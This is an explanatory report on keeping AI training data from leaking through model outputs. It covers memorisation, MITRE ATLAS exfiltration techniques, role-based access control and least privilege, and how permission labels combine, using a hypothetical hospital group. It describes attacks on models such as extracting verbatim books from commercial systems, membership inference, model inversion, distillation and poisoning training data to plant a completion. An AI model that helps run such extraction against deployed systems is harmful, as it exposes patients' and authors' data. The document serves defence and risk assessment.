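# Access control for training data and inference APIs: preventing data exfiltration through model outputs

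## How data leaves a model through its answers

Access control means deciding who may read, change or use a resource, and enforcing that decision. For organisations that build or run artificial intelligence, it mainly covers the data used to train a model and the interface through which people query the finished model. Access to both needs to be considered together because a model can reproduce some of its training data. Someone who has no right to open a training file, and cannot break into the server that holds it, may still get part of its contents by asking the model.

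### Training data, weights and the inference API

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program sets using training data. The program has the model predict each next piece of text in a passage, compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this across all the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the result as a fixed set of weights that gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The dog barked at the", for instance, "cat" may be more probable than "moon". To write an answer, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Some software always picks the most probable token, but more often it draws at random, so the same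 question can get different answers from unchanged weights.

Most users reach a model through an inference API, without handling its weights. Inference means running a trained model, and the API lets people and programs send it queries and receive answers. A chat window is usually a front end to such an API. The operator can place other components, such as a filter on answers, between the caller and the weights, so a deployed system may withhold text that its weights encode. These safeguards can fail. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained long passages of books from four commercial systems, two of which complied with a plain request.

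### How a model comes to memorise

In machine learning, memorisation means that a model's weights encode particular training data in a way that lets someone recover it from the model. In most contexts, a model spreads its probability over many plausible next tokens. When it has memorised a passage, it assigns nearly all the probability at each token to the one that appeared in the training data.

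Lemley and Cooper report an extreme case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. When they tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the model produced no near-verbatim text. It wrote a different story in a similar voice, but included the names of characters from the novel that the prompt had not mentioned. This matters for protecting personal data because a leaked name or diagnosis can do harm even without the original wording around it.

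Researchers can partly explain why a model memorises one book and not another. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that extractable memorisation rises with model size and with the number of times a passage recurs in the training data. Early attacks also recovered rare and sensitive passages, so rarity does not guarantee safety. Estimates of the memorised share of training sequences range from 0.1% to 10%. Lemley and Cooper warn against reading these as general facts, because each is an average for a particular model, dataset and measurement method.

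Training data extraction means querying a model until it reproduces passages of its training data exactly or nearly so. Matching text alone does not prove extraction. If a doctor pastes a letter into the prompt and asks for it back, a capable model will repeat it whether or not the letter was in its training data. Stock phrases are a subtler source of error, because a good model can guess them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore run the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and use the results as a baseline. They call a passage memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than ordinary predictability can explain. The correction is large for short passages. OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, completed ten-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as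 endings from its own training data.

A failed extraction does not prove that a model hasn't memorized a passage. Cooper and colleagues note that a model can encode a passage without reproducing it under the prompts a tester tries. They use "extractable memorization" only for passages that a caller would almost certainly obtain within a realistic number of queries. Under that definition, usage limits can make a passage impractical to extract without changing the model's weights.

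### What counts as exfiltration through outputs

Exfiltration through outputs means obtaining protected information from a model's answers, without access to its files or servers. The caller may have a valid account. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, lists the practice as "Exfiltration via AI Inference API" (AML.T0024) in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

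Stealing the weight file is different from extracting data through a model's answers, and ATLAS lists theft by ordinary hacking separately, as AML.T0025. Someone who has copied the weights can query the model privately for as long as they like, and logins, usage caps and answer filters at the API cannot stop them. A breach of the database that holds the original records yields those records complete and in order, whereas a model's answers may mix true fragments with plausible inventions that the reader cannot reliably tell apart.

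People also confuse exfiltration with an employee pasting a confidential contract into a public chatbot. In that case, someone entitled to have the contract puts it into the system, giving it to a company that may not be. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *artificial intelligence sensitive information disclosure* treats such pasting separately from leaks through connected data sources. Pasting can still lead to exfiltration later. If the chatbot's operator trains a new model on its users' conversations, the contract becomes training data, and the model might reveal it in response to another customer's query.

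A model's answers can leak training records, documents that the system fetches at answer time, and the model's abilities. What follows mainly concerns training records. Many assistants fetch documents by searching a store of files for each question and placing the relevant passages in the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). MITRE's *Data from AI Services* warns that such an assistant may have access to sources that its users cannot open directly, so a badly configured one can reveal files that a user has no permission to read. A model's abilities leak through model extraction, in which a caller collects its answers to build a copy of what it can do. This is usually called distillation when the caller trains a new model on those answers. Extraction need not expose any patient's or author's data, but the owner loses the value of the work that went into the model.

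ATLAS divides AML.T0024 into three sub-techniques and gives each a maturity rating.

| Sub-technique | What the caller obtains | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0024.000, Infer Training Data Membership | Knowledge of whether a given record was in the training data | Feasible |
| AML.T0024.001, Invert AI Model | Training data reconstructed from the confidence scores that accompany answers | Feasible |
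| AML.T0024.002, Extract AI Model | A working copy of the model, trained on its collected answers | Realized |

Membership alone can be sensitive. If a psychiatric clinic trained the model on its own patients' records, a person's presence in the training set reveals that they were a patient. MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* (AML.T0057) covers sensitive information that a prompt draws out of a language model, whether the source is training data, a connected data store or another user. It fits a model that recites a passage better than the first two entries do, because the caller needs no confidence scores and learns more than membership.

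In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" if it has succeeded in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. By these ratings, most of the field evidence on AML.T0024 is about copying a model's abilities, in campaigns that collect answers in bulk, while the evidence on training records comes mainly from laboratories. Training records may still be taken without anyone noticing, because distillation needs a great many answers and tends to leave a visible trail, whereas a caller who extracts one patient's diagnosis may look like any other user.

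### Why weights have no records to check

Conventional access control combines authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example by a password or an API key (a secret string that a program sends with each request). Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. *Input threats*, part of the AI guidance published by the software-security foundation OWASP, applies both checks to models and calls this model access control. It governs who may query a model, while protecting the stored model file is a separate task. The checks don't establish why someone is querying the model, and OWASP lists authorised insiders among the remaining risks.

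A hypothetical hospital group shows where the second check can fail. The group keeps the records of its cardiology, psychiatry and billing departments separate, but trains one assistant on all three sets. It offers the assistant through an API to its own staff and to two outside partners, an insurer and a university research team.

Before the assistant existed, when a cardiologist requested a psychiatric note, the database found the note, compared its permission label with the cardiologist's rights, and denied the request. The label states who may read the data and for what purpose. This procedure works because the note is a separate object with an address, and because the database identifies the requested object before it replies.

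The assistant's weights contain no separate psychiatric note that the hospital could label. Training on the psychiatric notes changed numbers that the model also uses for cardiology, billing and ordinary English. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build models generally cannot say precisely which pieces of information a model retains or where it keeps them. The software never looks up "the psychiatric note" while writing an answer, so there is no such step at which it could check permission. Removing the sensitive knowledge from the weights is also difficult. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes separating such knowledge cleanly from a model's shared abilities as nearly impossible without degrading the model. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Permissioned LLMs* that an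 organisation's carefully built access structures can break down completely once a model fine-tuned (trained further) on separated data answers people with different privileges.

Fetched documents are less difficult to control. They remain separate files until the system retrieves them, and the hospital can check each one against the rights of the person asking. This check has to come before retrieval. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a healthcare dataset built around four staff roles, stresses that once restricted text is in the prompt, the answer may still reveal more than the user is entitled to know.

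The closest measurements of how much the insurer would learn from the hospital's assistant come from Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. They tested EHRMamba2, a model that reads and writes sequences of medical codes, on the hospital records it was trained on. They removed every code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis from each prompt, then measured how well the model's output still pointed to that diagnosis, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given only demographic facts such as age and sex, the model scored between 0.55 and 0.62 for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. Given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, it scored between 0.72 and 0.75.

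A better prediction can come from reasonable medical inference rather than leakage, as when the model suggested HIV after a very low count of a certain immune cell. In another case, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its runs for a 48-year-old about whom the prompt said little more than a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that case for further testing as possible memorisation. The study covers one model of coded records, so its figures will not transfer directly to an assistant that writes prose. Still, the pattern suggests the hospital should worry less about a stranger with a name and an age, who gets little, than about an insurer that already holds half of a patient's file and is much better placed to obtain the rest.

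### Before training and at the API

The hospital cannot check permissions inside the weights, so it has to control the data before training and the model's answers afterwards. Before training, it can decide which records go into the training set and which people and programs may handle them on the way. A model cannot memorise text it never received. But Cooper and colleagues treat near-duplicates as equivalent to the original, and hospitals copy text freely. If a psychiatrist's summary also appears in a letter in the cardiology file, leaving out the psychiatry department's records does not keep the summary out of the model.

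At the API, the hospital can control who sends queries, how many they send, and what the model returns. Its rules can differ by caller, so a psychiatrist can get information from a psychiatric record that an insurer cannot. Leaving the record out of training would withhold it from both. However, a record used in training stays in the weights, so the API rules have to hold for every query as long as the model is in service.

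## Roles and least privilege for people and programs that handle training data

Until training starts, the hospital group's records are separate files, so the hospital can use ordinary access control to decide who opens each file and log every read. But many staff and contractors need some access to import the records, remove names, label passages, run the training or test the result, and so do the programs that handle much of this work. Any of these people or programs can leave a copy of the data behind.

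### How role-based access control works

In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator grants permissions to a role, such as "annotator", and then assigns people or programs to that role. When an annotator leaves, the administrator removes one assignment instead of finding every folder that person could open. This saves work because jobs change less often than the people who do them. According to a history by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn published a model of RBAC in 1992, and a later version became a US industry standard in 2004.

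Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, divided RBAC into a base model and two optional additions. The base model has users, roles, permissions and sessions. A role is a job function together with its authority. A permission approves one kind of access to one or more objects, and can be as broad as a whole network or as narrow as one field of one record. A user may hold several roles, and opens a session by activating some or all of them. If PA is the set of all pairs (p, r) in which role r holds permission p, the permissions available in session s are

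permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }

Activating another role can add rights but never remove them. An engineer who is also authorized to export data can keep the export role inactive until it is needed, so that a faulty script run in the meantime cannot send any data out.

The first addition is a role hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. In Sandhu and colleagues' medical example, a physician inherits a health-care provider's permissions, and a primary-care physician inherits from both. Hierarchies can spread access further than intended. If the hospital places a "head of data science" above the data roles of all three departments, an account with that role can read psychiatry, cardiology and billing records. Sandhu and colleagues suggest "private roles" for permissions that should not pass upwards.

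The second addition is a set of constraints, the best known of which makes two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. This enforces separation of duties, the accounting rule that the person who orders goods should not also pay for them. The hospital could require one person to request an export of training data and another to approve it. The constraint works only if each person has a single user identity. An engineer who can also log in as the training program counts as two users, and may hold both roles without being detected.

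RBAC can specify who may approve a training run and who may start one, but a separate workflow has to ensure that the approval comes first. A role also differs from a user group, which in many systems is only a list of people. On a Unix computer, an administrator can quickly list a group's members, but may have to search the entire file system to learn what the group can open. For training data, the hospital needs to find out quickly both who has access and what they can open.

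### Owner-granted, mandatory and attribute-based control

An organisation can use several alternatives to RBAC, either in place of it or alongside it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) defines the main ones.

Under discretionary access control, anyone with access to a file can pass it on or grant their rights to others. Most shared folders work this way. This suits a small research team, but a psychiatry department loses control of its notes as soon as one authorized reader shares them.

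Mandatory access control takes that choice away. The system compares a label on the data with the reader's clearance, and a reader cannot pass the data to someone at a different level. Armed forces use such labels for classified documents. A permission label on a psychiatric note can work the same way if the hospital's software enforces it and staff cannot change it.

Attribute-based access control allows or denies each request using rules about the user, the action, the resource and the circumstances, such as the time or place. For example, a rule might let annotators read cleaned notes while they are on hospital premises during a project's working hours. Such rules are more precise than roles, but they make it harder to work out in advance everything a given person could read.

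These categories overlap. NIST notes that an organisation can implement RBAC as either mandatory or discretionary access control, depending on whether individual users may assign roles. Sandhu and colleagues describe systems that apply several methods and allow access only if every one permits it.

Information flow control limits where data may travel, regardless of who reads it later. NIST treats it separately from access control, which limits who may read the data. In one of NIST's examples, a tag on a set of personal data forbids combining it with other types of data. The hospital could use such a tag to keep psychiatric notes out of a folder that feeds the general training set, even when the person moving them is allowed to read them.

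### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access its task requires. The principle comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which applied it to every program and every user of a system. It matters as much for programs as for people, because a training program may read millions of records that no employee ever opens.

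RBAC is a way of assigning access, while least privilege is a standard for how much access to assign, though people often treat them as the same thing. Suppose the hospital gives a single "data team" role access to every record in the group and assigns 40 people to it. This uses RBAC properly but clearly breaches least privilege. The hospital could instead meet the standard without roles by giving each of the 40 people individual permissions for exactly what they need, but those permissions would be laborious to maintain.

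Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that RBAC supports least privilege but cannot enforce it, because a security officer can configure roles badly. NIST likewise warns that RBAC can increase privacy risk when a role gives its holders access to more information than they need. Someone therefore has to compare each role's permissions with the work its holders do, and do so again when that work changes.

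### From acquisition to deletion

The right amount of access changes at each stage of a dataset's life. The most detailed official advice on those stages is in *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

**Acquisition.** The hospital collected its records for treatment and billing, so before anyone copies them into a training store, a data steward in each department documents where they came from, which consent or licence covers the new use, what its purpose is and who may read them. The purpose and the list of permitted readers form the permission label. The steward has to establish whether a patient's consent covers training an assistant that an insurer will query, because few people at later stages will know enough to ask. An import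 program then copies the approved records to the store and loses its access when the transfer ends. The NSA recommends digitally signing the dataset at this point and keeping a signed, append-only log of its origin and later changes. People can add entries to an append-only log but cannot alter old ones, so nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed.

Once the hospital has imported the raw records into storage, hardly anyone needs to read them. The cleaning program needs access, and a custodian may need it for an hour or two to investigate a fault. Encryption helps only if the hospital restricts the keys as tightly as the records, because anyone who can use a key can read the data, whatever their role. The log should record who opened which file, when and for what stated reason. It should identify records by number and omit their text, so that it doesn't become another copy of the data.

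**Cleaning and labelling.** A cleaning program replaces names and other identifying details and writes the result to a separate store. Annotators, who mark passages to show the model what they contain, work only on the cleaned text. Each annotator sees one batch at a time in a viewer without a download button, and loses access on submitting it. Cleaning tools often come from outside the organisation. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "confinement" when a borrowed program can read data but cannot release it. Today an engineer can approximate this by running the tool without a network connection. The NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that permanent changes be added as new entries.

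Engineers write the training code, but they rarely need to read the records it uses. The code runs under a service account, an account for software instead of a person. In a draft outline on AI security, NIST (2026) suggests that organisations consider a unique, unshared identity for each training pipeline, and that they limit service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. An organisation can go further by issuing a credential when a run starts and letting it expire when the run ends, so that anyone who finds it later can't use it.

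The right to start a training run needs as much protection as the right to read the data. An engineer who cannot open psychiatric notes could still name them in a settings file, have the service account train a model on them, and then query the model. *Baseline Security Controls*, guidance from the US research institute RAND, includes role-based limits on who may start or modify training. The hospital should also have a second person check the datasets against their permission labels before the run begins. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of rule a "prescript", a step that people must complete before access and that lets someone judge whether the access is needed. The log records the dataset and code versions, who started and approved the run, and where the program saved the resulting weights.

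**Evaluation.** Most testers need the model and a separate set of test questions, not the training data. Tests for memorisation are an exception, because they compare a model's output with the text it was trained on. For these tests, the hospital can give one evaluator temporary access to a sample, or let a program make the comparison and report only the scores. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence security* advises separating the roles of model developer, security reviewer and deployment operator, and requiring a check on the origin of the training data before a model goes into service.

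**Retention and deletion.** The steward should set an expiry date at acquisition, when the purpose is still clear. A separate role should hold the right to delete, since a careless deletion can destroy evidence as well as data. The NSA recommends securely erasing drives before an organisation reuses or discards them, for example by destroying the encryption key. Deletion is awkward in an append-only database, but the NSA accepts that organisations may need to remove older material from it. The hospital can erase a file and keep a record that it existed, with its fingerprint (a short code computed from the contents). Erasing the file does not change a model that has already trained on it.

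The table gives one possible division of roles for the hospital group. Each department has its own steward, so the cardiology steward cannot approve the use of psychiatric notes.

| Role | May read | May write | May export | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department data steward | Own department's records | Permission labels, consent and source entries | No | On leaving the post |
| Import service | Records approved for transfer | Raw store | No | After the transfer |
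| Cleaning service | Raw store | Cleaned store | No | After each job |
| Annotator | One batch of cleaned text | Annotations | No | On submitting the batch |
| Machine-learning engineer | A small invented sample | Training code and settings | No | End of the project |
| Training service | The approved dataset version | Model weights | No | End of the run |
| Evaluator | Test set, model answers, an approved sample if needed | Test results | Scores only | End of the evaluation |
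| Run and export approver | Requests, labels, test results | Approval or refusal | No | On leaving the post |
| Export operator | The approved file | Nothing | To the named recipient | After one transfer |
| Deletion operator | File names and expiry dates | Deletions | No | After each approved deletion |
| Security officer | Role definitions | Role assignments | No | On leaving the post |
| Auditor | Logs | Audit findings | No | End of the audit |

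The approver cannot also hold the engineer's or the export operator's role. The security officer assigns roles but cannot take any role that gives access to patient data. Sandhu and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which administrators manage permissions they cannot use. The table omits the insurer and the university because they only query the finished assistant, under separate rules for API callers.

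NIST provides for an audited override of access controls when there is a threat to human life, which a doctor treating an unconscious patient may need. Training a model is never that urgent, so the training store does not need one.

### Copies that leave the store

A role table controls access only to the places its designers thought of, and they can overlook notebooks, the files in which data scientists often work. A notebook stores code together with its output, so a researcher who prints ten patient rows to check a calculation also saves those rows in the file. If the researcher later publishes the notebook to share the code, the patient data are published too.

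The best public evidence of this problem comes from UK Biobank, a research database with genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 British volunteers. It gives approved researchers de-identified data, which omit names and addresses. In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, a privacy researcher posting as Cynddl counted 110 copyright takedown notices that UK Biobank had sent to the code-sharing site GitHub by April 2026, covering 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers. A Guardian investigation, summarised in Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, found that one exposed dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's cooperation, a reporter found that person's diagnoses using their month and year of birth and the details of one major operation.

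In April 2026, UK Biobank also discovered an offer to sell participant data in China. UK Biobank (2026) called this a serious breach of its agreement with the research institutions involved, but said the data it supplies contain no directly or indirectly identifying information. The Guardian's test makes it hard to accept that the data contain nothing indirectly identifying, because a neighbour or an insurer may well know when someone was born and when they had heart surgery.

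These cases show that people with legitimate access leak data, often by accident. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because we can't tell from the number of takedown notices how many researchers held the data or how many copies went unnoticed. The cases also come from medical research in general, only some of which involves training AI models. There is little direct evidence on how often AI teams can read more training data than they need, or on how many leaks narrower roles would prevent. The researchers in the GitHub cases had permission to read the data, so a working environment that blocks downloads would have helped more than a shorter list of readers, although a smaller extract would have limited the damage.

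UK Biobank now searches public code sites every day. According to UK Biobank, a fast scan first checks the whole history of every file for patterns such as participant numbers, and an AI system then reads suspicious repositories. Checking the history matters because deleting a patient table from the current version usually leaves it in earlier ones. But the scan finds data only after publication, when others may already have copied it.

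### Embeddings, checkpoints and old prompts

An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that software can find other texts with a similar meaning. A file of embeddings is in effect a copy of the texts, although engineers may treat it as harmless because nobody can read it directly. For example, someone who can search the hospital's embeddings for "schizophrenia" and see which patient numbers come back learns what those patients' notes contain. The NSA advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. By that rule, embeddings of psychiatric notes should carry the same label as the notes.

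Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a training program saves at intervals, so that it can resume after a fault. A long run may leave dozens of them on a shared disk. Anyone who copies one has the model's weights and can bypass the controls at the API. If the hospital finds a psychiatric letter in the cardiology data, removes it and trains again, the earlier checkpoints still reflect the letter. Checkpoints therefore need an expiry date and the same restrictions as the most sensitive data in the run.

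Prompts logged for one purpose may later be used for another. When the assistant goes into service, a psychiatrist may paste a patient's history into a question, and the system may keep the conversation so that support staff can fix faults. A year later, the training team may want to use those conversations to improve the next model. The NSA recommends securing new data and user feedback to the same standard as training data. The hospital therefore has to send the old prompts through acquisition again, with a fresh check on consent and purpose. It should also reconsider who could read them in the meantime, because a support role designed for error messages may have given its holders access to clinical notes.

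### Roles that accumulate rights

Access tends to grow because people seldom complain about having too much. An engineer who joins the cleaning team for a month may keep that role after moving to evaluation. An administrator may also give the evaluator role access to the raw store to solve one urgent problem, and every later evaluator then inherits that access. This second kind of growth is harder to spot because every employee still holds the correct role for their job.

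NIST's control on least privilege, AC-6, permits only the access that users, or processes acting for them, need to accomplish their assigned tasks. Its enhancement AC-6(7), reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires organisations to review privileges periodically and to reassign or remove those they can no longer justify. A reviewer should examine the permissions within each role as well as the list of people who hold it. Logs make this much easier because they show which permissions go unused. If no evaluator has opened the raw store in six months, the evaluator role probably does not need access to it.

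NIST points out that some systems do not apply a user's removal from a group until the user next tries to open a file. A training job that already has the psychiatric data open could therefore keep reading it for days. The hospital needs a way to stop the job, and short-lived credentials help if the system checks them during the run as well as at the start.

### What current guidance leaves open

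The official advice mostly applies familiar security practice to AI. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), a report from a US think tank, concludes that existing standards for access control, monitoring and encryption could mitigate many of the risks to AI data. The exception it makes is deliberately corrupted training data, which requires filtering methods that those standards do not cover well. Most of the tools a hospital needs to control who reads its records before training already exist.

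The NSA recommends classifying data by sensitivity and setting access controls to match, but it says less about which roles to create and does not specify who should read what at each stage. Much of its advice concerns tampering. It tells organisations to secure data against insiders from the moment of ingestion, with the stated aim of preventing unauthorised modification. A digital signature will reveal that someone changed a psychiatric note, but it won't stop anyone from reading the note.

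RAND's baseline includes limits on who may start training, role-based access to data, least privilege for anyone handling sensitive data, and continuous monitoring for unauthorised access. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks further controls by how much risk they could reduce, using a weighted sum of the threats each control addresses. The ranking therefore reflects expert judgement about threats and does not measure how many leaks the controls have prevented.

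NIST is still developing a series of AI "overlays", which adapt the general SP 800-53 controls to particular kinds of AI system. Its January 2026 outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. The outline applies least privilege to people, services and AI agents throughout a model's life, and NIST expects their permissions to change from one stage to the next. NIST also assumes that exfiltration may do less damage during development, where ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. The UK Biobank leaks are a reason for caution about that assumption, since approved users can take data out despite those methods, without breaking into anything.

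A hospital building a language-model assistant would need the later volumes on generative AI and on AI developers. NIST planned to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and to complete the series in 2027. In October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)*, after an executive order required US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The latest draft on the project page was still the January outline on predictive AI.

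## What permissions a trained model inherits from its data

The hospital's records carry permission labels when they enter training, and the hospital has to decide what label the finished assistant should carry. The assistant may need a stricter label than ordinary software that is open to anyone with a staff login. If a model can reproduce parts of its training data, and nothing in an answer marks which records produced it, the hospital cannot sort permitted answers from forbidden ones by their source. Anyone allowed to query the assistant then has some chance of reading any record it was trained on. Permission to query therefore amounts to permission to read every record, so the model should carry the strictest combination of its data's labels.

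### How labels combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out how to label a result computed from several inputs. Denning writes A → B when information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B for the class of anything computed from A and B together. Two conditions determine A ⊕ B:

- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B
- if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C

Under the first condition, the result is at least as restricted as each input. Without it, someone could remove the label from a secret number by adding zero to it. Under the second, the result is no more restricted than necessary, so a reader cleared for both inputs may also see the result. Mathematicians call A ⊕ B the join of the two classes. They call an ordering a lattice if every pair has a join and a matching lower bound.

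One of Denning's examples is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of categories, and the join is their union. Medical and financial information together may flow only to places marked with both categories. By the same rule, the hospital's assistant gets the label

{cardiology} ∪ {psychiatry} ∪ {billing} = {cardiology, psychiatry, billing}

and a caller needs clearance for all three.

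*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to trained models. Each record's label lists the users who may read it instead of the record's categories. Labels combine by intersection, so the combined list includes only users who may read every record. Suppose the hospital's labels give the access shown in the first three columns below. The last column follows from this rule.

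| Caller | Cardiology records | Psychiatry records | Billing records | Assistant trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | Yes | No | No | No |
| Psychiatrist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Billing clerk | No | No | Yes | No |
| Insurer | No | No | Yes | No |
| University team | Yes | No | No | No |
| Patient-safety officer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the patient-safety officer may query the assistant, and only to investigate an incident, because the officer may open records only for that purpose. Nobody else the hospital built it for may use it. Real labels are often finer, which restricts use further. If the insurer may read only its own customers' bills, and each psychiatrist only their own patients' notes, then they may not use even a model trained on a single department's records. Wutschitz and colleagues allow for the case where nobody has access to a whole training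 set.

They call the protection they want non-interference. For a group of callers U, let D_U be the records that every member of U may read. A system f satisfies non-interference if, for every query x, every set S of possible answers and any two datasets D and D′,

D_U = D′_U implies Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

Changing records that a caller cannot read must leave the probability of every answer unchanged. If a hospital replaced every psychiatric note, a cardiologist who cannot read them should still get the same answers with the same probabilities. An assistant trained on the notes will generally fail this test even if it never quotes one, because the notes have shifted its weights.

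The hospital may still decide to let cardiologists use the assistant. Wutschitz and colleagues call this declassification, which means deliberately widening the group authorised to see the data. The combined label shows that the hospital needs the psychiatry steward's agreement, since the psychiatric notes gain new potential readers. The hospital could also avoid a single combined label by training separate models or by keeping sensitive records in a document store.

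Strict labels can spread until every piece of data is labelled "everything", and then they no longer help anyone decide who may read it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this "label explosion". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels precisely through a language model as an open problem, and suggests graded labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. Both papers concern data that an AI agent reads while it works, but the difficulty is the same for training data. Until graded labels work, the hospital has to choose between the full combination and a human judgement that the risk is small enough.

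### Which records a model gives back

A model can reproduce some of its training records, but probably not most of them. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that memorisation increases more than proportionally with repetition, and that models seldom memorise samples with few duplicates. *Hubble* (2025) compares models whose training data contained planted test passages. An 8-billion-parameter model memorised less of them when it trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, because the passages made up a smaller share of the data. Smaller models tended to forget passages that appeared only early in training.

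These findings are little reassurance for a hospital that fine-tunes a ready-made model on its own records, because those records make up most or all of the fine-tuning data and come last in training.

Unusual records, such as those of a patient with a very rare syndrome, remain at risk even if they appear only once in the training data, since attacks succeed mostly on outliers. Finding the exposed records by testing and removing them only partly solves the problem. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) found that removing the most vulnerable records and retraining the model only doubled privacy, when simple arithmetic predicted a 15-fold improvement, because records that had been safe became vulnerable. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found a similar effect with email addresses. Removing some addresses and retraining could make others extractable,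 and adding more personal data put the existing addresses at greater risk.

Whether a model reproduces a particular record therefore depends partly on the rest of the training set. The combined label overstates the danger for most patients, but the hospital cannot permanently loosen the label on records that test as safe, because it would have to repeat the tests whenever the training set changed.

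### Text that was never in the training data

If the hospital could trace each answer to its sources, it would need to check only those sources' labels. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that this is impossible for a single model fine-tuned on everything, because no one can attribute its answers with certainty to anything narrower than the entire dataset. The hospital could search its training files for the wording of an answer, but a match would not prove that the matching record produced it.

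Finding no exact match for a passage in the training data is weak evidence that a model cannot reproduce it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it completed the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. They then deleted those passages from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. The new model still completed up to 40% of the passages when only exact copies had been deleted, and about 1% when the deletion covered every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage.

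For every surviving passage that they looked up, the researchers found near-copies that the filter had missed, which explained why the passage survived. Stricter filters left mostly predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, found that many of the passages memorised in the first place were software licences and other boilerplate. Hospitals have plenty of similar text, such as consent forms and standard discharge advice.

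Liu and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the training data can make a model complete a chosen text even when the data contains no matching run of that text. Searching the data for matches therefore cannot rule out that someone deliberately trained the model to reproduce it.

The assistant may therefore still reveal what a psychiatric note says even if the note was left out of training. Another department's files may contain a copy, and even if they don't, a list of the patient's drugs may imply what the note says. That list may well be labeled "cardiology", and the combined label is only as accurate as the labels that go into it.

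### How small a chance counts as access

The combined label treats any chance of reading a record as access. The hospital could argue for wider access if it trained the assistant so that no single record had much effect on it. Differentially private training does this by limiting how far each record can move the weights and adding random noise to the updates. The probability of getting any particular model then stays nearly the same whether or not any one record is in the training set.

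Wutschitz and colleagues state the guarantee for one person's data as a whole. If D and D′ differ only in the data of one person, then for any set S of possible outcomes

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The operator chooses the differential privacy parameters ε and δ, and smaller values give more protection. Ignoring δ, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when ε is 10. Wutschitz and colleagues say that in theory only ε values up to 1 offer meaningful protection, although values up to 10 have stopped concrete attacks in practice.

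The guarantee also weakens when several people's records contain the same fact. If five relatives' files all mention an inherited condition, the factor at ε = 1 rises from 2.7 to e⁵, or about 148. Full non-interference requires both ε and δ to be zero, which a program can achieve only by ignoring the sensitive data. Choosing a larger value for either is therefore a decision to declassify. The guarantee does not by itself limit how much text callers can extract.

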